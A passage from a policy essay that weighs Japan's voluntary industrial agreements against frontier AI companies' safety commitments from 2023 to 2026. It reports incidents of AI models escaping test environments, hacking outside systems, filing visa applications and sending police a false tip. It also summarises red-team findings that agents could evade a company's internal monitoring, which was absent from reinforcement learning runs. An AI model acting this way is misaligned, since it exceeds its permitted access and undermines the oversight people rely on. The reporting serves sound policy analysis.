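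All the terms in the compliance condition therefore shifted in favour of compliance. Loans and better design reduced c, good relations with neighbours raised b, and court rulings made L much larger than anything a mayor could threaten. *The Roles of Voluntariness and Coercion in Japanese Pollution Control Agreements* examines whether the agreements count as voluntary, and distinguishes voluntariness from coercion.

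Defenders of these agreements would say they were meant to be combined with regulation. *Japanese Approaches to Environmental Management* (2000) argues that the combination let Japan enforce its policies fairly smoothly, with few legal sanctions. It calls the result an "anti-pollution miracle", which is generous because it came only after thousands of people had fallen ill.

Unlike the export limits, these promises held despite a real cost. They also prepared the way for law, which did not replace them. National standards became the minimum, and local governments kept negotiating stricter terms for particular plants. Yokohama had agreements with 30 sites in 2022, and a city ordinance now provides for such agreements.

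### Keidanren's climate plan

Keidanren announced its Voluntary Action Plan on the Environment in June 1997, six months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits for greenhouse gases. The plan aimed to keep carbon dioxide emissions from industry and energy production in 2010 below their 1990 level. By 1997 several northern European countries had introduced carbon taxes, and Japanese industry did not want one.

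Each industry association set its own target and chose how to measure it. It could promise to limit its total emissions or energy use, or only the amount per unit of output. A target per unit of output allowed total emissions to rise if the industry grew. The steelmakers promised to use 10 per cent less energy than in 1990, and the electricity companies promised to emit 20 per cent less carbon dioxide for each unit of power.

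Keidanren published the results every year. From 1998, government advisory councils, including MITI's Industrial Structure Council, reviewed them, and in 2002 Keidanren added a committee of outside experts. Neither the councils nor the committee could fine an industry that fell short, although the government came to rely on the plan as part of its programme for meeting Japan's Kyoto target.

By Keidanren's count, average emissions from 2008 to 2012 were about 12 per cent below 1990, so industry as a whole comfortably beat its target. It is unclear how much of the reduction was due to the plan, because companies might have bought the same efficient equipment anyway to save on expensive fuel, and the 2008 financial crisis also reduced emissions by cutting output.

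Evaluators face the same difficulty with most schemes of this kind. In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed voluntary environmental agreements and found that participants usually met their targets, but that few schemes had clearly achieved more than would have happened without them. Almost every large Japanese industry joined Keidanren's plan, so there was no similar group outside it for comparison. Nobody has a reliable figure for the plan's effect beyond business as usual, which could be anywhere from nothing to a useful part of the 12 per cent.

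Keidanren's supporters reasonably argue that an industry association knows far better than a ministry what its members' furnaces can do, that a yearly public report puts some pressure on a company, and that a plan can start at once, while a tax may take parliament years. Some of the promises also cost money. When the electricity companies fell behind, they bought large quantities of foreign emission credits, which let them count reductions abroad as their own. They still missed their target, partly because they burned more fuel after Japan shut down its nuclear plants following the 2011 Fukushima accident.

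In the compliance condition, c was mostly low because the industries wrote their own targets. The main gain, b, was that the government would not impose a tax or compulsory limits as long as the plan seemed to be working. There was no direct penalty, and the indirect penalty of a tax or limits became less likely the more the government relied on the plan.

Critics blame the plan for delaying legislation. Japan introduced a carbon tax in 2012, but the rate rose to only ¥289 a tonne, and parliament did not pass a law for compulsory emissions trading until 2025. The timing fits the criticism, but the electricity companies' long fight against solar power suggests that Keidanren was powerful enough to oppose a tax even without the plan. The plan probably made a delay easier to defend, since ministers could point to yearly reports that targets were being met.

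### Who could punish a broken promise

The climate plan had much in common with the visions. Companies helped to write it, a council reviewed it, and the same federation represented those who would bear the cost. This process may be good enough when the aim is to build something. If a ministry and its companies agree to make more computers and then fail, they lose the most, so they have a strong reason to fix the problem.

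When companies agree to hold back, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't party to the agreement. Yokohama's residents, who breathed the air, could petition, inspect and eventually sue. American senators, acting for car workers, could revive their bill. Nobody in a similar position could penalize Keidanren's members for missing a target, and most of the people worst affected by climate change lived abroad or were not yet born.

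The export limits had a strong outside enforcer and nearly perfect compliance, but they mostly enriched the companies that were supposed to be making a sacrifice. An official who asks rival companies to hold back together, as some proposals for frontier AI would, needs to find out whether the companies are giving something up or raising their prices.

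## What AI companies promised governments and what they did, 2023 to 2026

Japanese companies kept promises of restraint most reliably when someone outside the agreement could punish them for breaking it. Since 2023, frontier AI companies have promised governments that they would test their models, guard them against theft and, in one case, not build a model at all if they could not make it safe enough. Most of the benefit of keeping these promises goes to people outside the companies, as it did with clean air in Yokohama, so it matters who can find out when a company breaks one.

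### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous behaviour before release, to report publicly on the models' abilities and limits, and to protect their weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same ground, but nobody set a deadline or appointed an inspector.

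In October 2023, President Biden added some legal force to the companies' promises. His executive order directed federal agencies to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China and Naver from South Korea, made the promise that could hurt their business most. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release any model it could not keep below that level. This promise resembled the steelmakers' output limits of 1965, because a company that kept it could lose customers to one that did not.

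In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results.

### How well the companies kept them

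*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had made the eight White House promises, using a detailed rubric and public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

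A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. But the promise was meant to reassure people outside the company, who could see only public evidence.

The high scores are also hard to attribute to the promises. OpenAI published a long safety report on its GPT-4 model in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would publish such reports. Evaluators of Keidanren's climate plan had similar trouble attributing results to the plan.

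The Seoul promise is easier to check because it called for companies to publish a framework. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months, but published it after six.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from the other frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. So difficulty does not fully explain the low scores, because at least one competitor had already written down the better practice.

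These grades are strict, come from people who want stricter rules, and are based on the companies' written frameworks. In practice, a company may be more or less careful than its framework. Even so, most companies had not said at what point they would stop developing a model. This was the most common weakness, and it matters because saying so was the central commitment they had made in Seoul.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that a pause by one careful company would not make the world safer if the others continued.

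That argument may be right. It also means that the cost of the promise, c in the compliance condition, depended on what rivals did, as it had for the carmakers who limited their exports. MITI could tell each carmaker that the others were bound too, but nobody has done this for the frontier AI companies.

### Early access for the government, June to September 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order mainly about computer security. He had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft had allowed the government 90 days with a new model before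 its release. The signed order allows 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the full text. The scheme has four parts:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
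2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is one of these.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that, for example, a power company can fix its software before attackers have the same tool.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence for AI models. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company that handed over its model one day before its partners got it would still meet the terms.

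The length of the window matters because it largely determines c. If a model would earn $10 million a day once on sale, holding it back for 90 days delays $900 million of revenue, and 30 days delays $300 million. If the company had already planned a month of its own testing, the government can work alongside it and the 30-day window delays no revenue. The change from 90 days to 30 may therefore have turned a real sacrifice into something most companies could accept without changing their plans.

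By then most of the large American developers had testing agreements with the Commerce Department body, but Meta did not. In June the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report with four unnamed sources. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) describes Meta as the only major US developer without a formal agreement, and its talks with the department as tense. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had quietly complied.

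Meta's reluctance is more informative than its rivals' consent because it suggests that the agreements included terms a company might not want to accept. It does not show how much the other companies gave up. OpenAI had let the institute test its models since 2024, so it gave up little by signing again.

In July the government was also negotiating with the companies over standards for releasing new models. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines, and who at home and abroad would get access, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Officials finished the testing framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a set of cybersecurity assessments, which leaves out other dangers such as help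 with biological weapons.

According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had still not published its August framework in September. Keeping a hacking test secret makes sense, because a hostile government could use it to train its own models, but the reason for withholding the timetable or the list of participants is less clear. MITI's visions were vague, but anyone could buy a copy and compare it with what companies built. Because the August framework was unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping to it.

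### The White House Accord

Over the summer, several companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the environment meant to contain them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these incidents to the wording of the agreement that followed.

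On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. It fills one page, with a second for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
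2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Banks use a similar design, in which risk managers, internal auditors, external auditors and the board check one another. An engineer who wants to hide a problem has to get it past several people with different employers or bosses. But the reports go no further than the company's board. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the public or the government what its auditor found, although in 2023 the companies promised to publish reports on their models.

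The board committee is also no more independent than the board itself. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who disagree with him, and xAI is now part of Musk's SpaceX. At companies like these, the committee could warn the person in charge but could hardly overrule him.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and he planned to name someone to oversee it. The text allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a vague reference that keeps a tougher regime possible. The companies had also expected regulation to replace their 2023 promises.

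The people in the room seem to have understood the Accord differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was still under discussion. Sacks treated it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology. One page of general language could accommodate all these positions, but a law or a decision about whether to stop a particular model could not.

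The companies were already taking or had already promised some of the four steps, according to the Associated Press story in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the approach as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

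Narayanan has a point about speed, since officials and companies agreed the Accord within weeks of the incidents and a statute would have taken far longer. But all six companies signed, including Meta, which had been resisting government testing three months earlier, so the signatures are little guide to who will keep the agreement.

A company's own decisions are better evidence. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. The halt probably hurt the company, but it also followed months of embarrassing disclosures. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI may have held back because it took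 the risk seriously, or because another incident that week would have been very damaging. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart, and the second would weaken once attention moved elsewhere.

### Reporting becomes "not optional"

Ten days after the voluntary approach began, the government asked for more. In late September Anthropic discovered that its models had used government systems without authorisation. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. Nobody had processed them, and the model had not broken into any system. Philadelphia's police said separately that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder.

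The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whom Trump had put in charge of the subject, announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes their full statement. The leaders based the demand partly on a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but the Accord's four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government. They did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

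This resembles MITI's administrative guidance. As with MITI, there may be penalties even though none were mentioned. Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's co-chairs, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. A company that broke a published safety promise might be open to such a suit, though the officials did not threaten one.

Criminal law looks less useful. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main American hacking statute applies to intentional access, and a company whose model got out of a test did not intend the access.

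Anthropic reported the incidents itself, which counts in its favour, because outsiders might not have connected a batch of odd visa applications to a language model. But at least eight days passed between the discovery and the call to the State Department. A standard of reporting "immediately" is hard to enforce when only the company knows when it discovered the incidents.

### Outside testers and the government's own

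One of the most detailed outside checks on a frontier company's controls began before anyone signed the Accord. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to watch the AI agents that work inside the company. Two researchers had deep access to the system, one from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI.

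They found several ways an agent could avoid being watched. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. This was a serious gap because a model in such a run acts, sometimes with real tools, before anyone has finished testing it. The findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July 2026. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

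In July, OpenAI, a future signatory, did not meet the first layer of the Accord, which calls for monitoring during training. OpenAI reported that it had closed this gap by October. The outsiders' access probably had more to do with this than the Accord did, since they were already inside the company when the problem came to light. The result is also limited, because two people examined one company for three weeks, with its permission. They showed what an agent could get away with, not that any agent had done so. *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, March 2026) describes an earlier three-week exercise of the same kind at another future signatory. But companies can decline such tests, and one with worse gaps would have more reason to do so.

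The government could in principle test every company on equal terms, and CAISSI exists to do something like this. CAISSI's position weakened during 2026. According to the Associated Press's November account, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That is less than $2 million for each of the six signatories, and CAISSI has other work. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in.

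CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings on how safe particular models are, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI is not trying to escape scrutiny, although a respected government test could also protect a company from blame when something goes wrong.

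Critics worried most about a change in who is in charge of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

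Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury an awkward result to please the industry. Others think that a small office with no permanent head will get more money and attention if it is close to the president. Both could be right. CAISSI would show its independence by publishing a result that embarrasses a company the White House favours, but nobody can judge that independence while it publishes nothing. The administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies carry out the Accord.

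### Voluntary schemes with a law behind them

Other governments have put some law behind voluntary cooperation. The table sets the main schemes side by side.

| Scheme | Who checks | What a company risks by breaking its word |
|---|---|---|
| White House promises, 2023 | Nobody was appointed | Bad publicity |
| Seoul promises, 2024 | Outside researchers who read the frameworks | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord, 2026 | The company, its auditor and its board | No stated penalty |
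| EU code of practice, 2025 | The European Commission | Fines under the AI Act |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Government inquiries | Official guidance, without fines |

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These makers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail, so thirteen independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from about 1,000 participants. The European Commission published the code in July 2025.

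Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Those that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while those that don't must prove it some other way and can expect more questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. Even if the company put the chance of a full fine at one in ten, its expected loss would be €120 million, enough to pay for a good deal of testing.

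The code is more specific than anything the companies promised in Washington. A signatory sends the Commission a report on each such model. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Anthropic's visa applications might not have counted as serious under these rules, since nobody was harmed, but a company that used the rules would at least have clear deadlines for reporting.

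OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later, Meta signed the White House Accord. The most likely reason is that the Accord committed it to less, though relations with Washington also matter more to an American company than relations with Brussels.

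The signatures mean less in Europe than they seem to. Because the Act binds Meta as well, signing mostly affects paperwork, and a company that signs may be no more committed to safety than one that refuses. The rules do not depend on that commitment, but they have other weaknesses. Companies still write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds, and the Commission has had the power to fine them for only a few months. A company can also legally avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its open models in 2024.

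California also passed a law, SB 53, in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty for companies that do business in the state. The federal government has resisted such laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among Trump's achievements a December 2025 order meant to spare AI companies from differing state rules.

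Japan's parliament passed a gentler law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act set up a headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister and required the government to write a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopted in December. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. When AI causes harm, officials can investigate and give the companies involved guidance and advice, but cannot fine anyone under the Act.

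The government justified this light law by arguing that Japan lagged in using AI and that existing laws on crime, copyright and personal data already covered many of the harms. A light law is also easier to revise as the technology changes. A MITI official of the 1970s would have recognised its published plan for a technology, duty to cooperate and guidance without penalties. But MITI could also rely on companies needing loans from public banks and approval for foreign licences. Today's officials must guide companies such as OpenAI and Google, which are based in California and need very little from the Japanese government. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 also bars officials from treating a company worse for declining to follow guidance.

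## Does the Japanese record carry over to frontier AI safety?

American officials, unlike those in Tokyo, have a lot that frontier AI companies need. They buy the companies' products, decide which chips can be exported and can create difficulties for a company in many smaller ways. Washington is therefore the better place to test whether the Japanese record carries over. In the ten weeks after six companies signed the White House Accord, the companies, their investors and the government showed that they understood the agreement differently.

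### What investors, officials and the public expect

In the prospectus for its stock market flotation, published in October, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Some of that length is legal caution, since a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

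In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do much of the work of building better ones, and it told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals. It also made clear that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, which the Associated Press called the biggest flotation ever.

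Eleven days later, its chief executive asked Congress to restrict what investors had just funded, proposing legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company can honestly raise money for this work and ask for legal limits on it, though the two positions appear contradictory.

Suppose two companies can each wait two months before using a new model to build the next. If neither waits, each earns 10. If both wait, each earns 9 plus a safety gain it values at 2, because an accident is less likely, for a total of 11. If only one waits, it earns 6 and its rival earns 13, and each also gets a safety gain of 1, for totals of 7 and 14. Each company does better by not waiting, whether its rival waits (14 against 11) or not (10 against 7), so both end up with 10 when they could have had 11. If a company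 that didn't wait were always fined 4, each would do better by waiting (11 against 10 if its rival waits, 7 against 6 if not).

A company also risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Its actions in the meantime are more informative. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports Amodei's announcement that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. For the law, he suggested 60 to 90 days. So the wait Anthropic accepted alone was less than a quarter of the shortest one it wanted for everyone. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its work on alignment. The delay is a real sacrifice if the company would otherwise have been ready to start, which outsiders cannot check.

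By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Private investors also want growth, but they ask for it less publicly.

The leading AI companies agree that they need outside limits but disagree about what those should be. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States but differed over Washington's role in it. By the end of November they had moved further apart on detail. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the government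 to be able to block training or releases, while OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI could outgrow people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a British proposal for a global pact on human control, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, saw "no path forward without regulation". Japan's carmakers were in a similar position in 1961, when they all wanted a strong industry but did not want the ministry's division of roles.

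The White House wants something different. Basu summarized the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stay with self-regulation. Companies respond readily when the government asks them to do more. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*, described a December 2025 meeting at the White House where 24 technology companies discussed using AI in government science. Officials do worry about security, as the dispute over code-breaking showed, but they mostly treat safety as a condition of American leadership, not as a reason to give up any of it.

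The public is not a party to any of these agreements. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred speed. Gallup asked before the hacking incidents of 2026, so opinion has probably not softened. Some people who feel strongly have begun to organise. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Others worry about their electricity bills, and seven companies responded by pledging at the White House to supply their own power for data centres, according to the journalist Hayley Smith. Surveys like Gallup's do not measure how much delay people would accept once it affected a medicine or a job, but few respondents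 seem to share investors' preference for speed.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic's terms of use

In the best-known clash of 2026, the government wanted a company to be less restrictive. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company's terms ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, arguing that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Amodei answered that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

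Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. At the end of February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for suppliers with ties to a hostile country. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. In October the company still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business, according to Nolan's headline.

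In the compliance condition, c was high for Anthropic because the limits were part of how it described itself to employees and customers. Losing the contract alone was a small penalty for a company that, by Mowshowitz's estimate, had $131 billion on hand by October. The label was potentially much worse, since other military suppliers might have had to stop using Claude, but Anthropic still kept the limits.

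The obvious comparison is MITI's 1965 quarrel with Sumitomo Metal, in which the ministry's threat was weaker than it looked. But the department had a choice of suppliers, which MITI never needed. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A government loses little by punishing a company it can replace. The other companies will have noticed that a safety limit can cost them government business.

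So the government can use its leverage against safety as easily as for it. Johnson's account assumes that the ministry knows what it wants the industry to become, but here one part of the government was punishing a company for its restrictions a few months before another part asked it to sign a promise of restraint.

### The reported request to pause code-breaking research

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two improvements its models made to known attacks. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use.

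Later findings did concern systems in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISSI that they were progressing much faster than expected toward breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He says the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team working with the agency.

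On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that did not mention such a request and announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to them and would not publish their methods. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It is therefore disputed whether officials asked for a pause or for something they would describe differently.

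The two sides did agree that today's encryption would become less safe and that everyone should move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. On 2 December the NSA publicly called for a faster move, and eight large technology companies backed it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the change in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The changeover is a good target by the standard of Japan's solar programme, because anyone inside the companies can tell whether a system has switched, and no company loses customers to a rival by finishing early.

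The companies and intelligence officials disagreed about who should decide what research continues. The companies believe that testing their own models is part of their job. Intelligence officials might reasonably think that a method for breaking encryption should stay inside the government. They may also have a less public reason, because the NSA does much of the world's most advanced code-breaking and gains when others do not look too closely at the same mathematics.

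Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the administration's group on the subject, used the episode to invoke the Accord. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes his statement that companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The Accord asks companies to control cyber risks from their models, but it has no rule on which mathematical research they may do. An official who wants cooperation can find support in almost any general promise, much as a MITI official could find it in a vision.

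### The argument by analogy

A pessimist about voluntary AI safety could use the Japanese record in this way:

1. Companies in Japan coordinated voluntarily with the government while certain conditions held. The government had leverage, both sides had a common target, rivalry inside the group was limited, the same domestic companies stayed in it, and officials understood the technology about as well as the companies did.
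2. Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions.
3. So voluntary coordination on AI safety will weaken.

The second premise is least accurate about leverage. The American government has plenty of it, but many offices share it. Before the AI boom, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Japan's Lessons for America* (2022) contrasted MITI, which combined state lending, commercial intelligence and industrial planning, with American policy, which was scattered among the White House, Congress and separate agencies. In 2026 one department buys models, another body tests them, a commission can sue over deceptive promises and intelligence officials make requests in private. A company that refuses one office may still be on good terms with another. Nobody has said that a company will lose a contract for ignoring the Accord.

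AI companies also get their money from different sources. Japanese manufacturers borrowed most of what they spent from banks that the authorities could influence. By Mowshowitz's estimate, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times the money it had on hand, and it will have to earn or raise the difference. Its shareholders and customers are therefore better able to speed it up than any official is to slow it down.

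The record on shared targets is mixed. "People must remain in control of the future", the title of an OpenAI statement, is close to what every signatory would endorse, but no one can measure it the way solar engineers measured cost per watt. Encryption has a target with a date, and government and industry worked well together on it. I expect the same for other narrow problems, such as testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, but less so for anything that determines when a company must stop.

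Rivalry is fierce, but it has not prevented all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, Bloomberg Law reported in *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They tested only models that were already public. Japanese chipmakers set a similar limit when they studied silicon together but kept their product designs private. Branstetter and Sakakibara's finding on market overlap was also fairly weak, so it cannot support a claim that close rivals never cooperate.

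The group of companies is less stable than Japan's was. Microsoft and Amazon made commitments to the White House in 2023 but did not sign the Accord. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is already among the leaders, a faster rise than Honda's in cars. A pact among six companies may not include the company that matters most in three years.

How much officials know varies by agency. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models thoroughly. Its cryptography experts probably know things the companies do not. CAISSI has a small budget and no permanent head. But the companies found the weaknesses, and the government learned of them because the companies chose to report them. MITI also depended on industry for information, so equal knowledge between government and industry was not quite the norm in Japan either.

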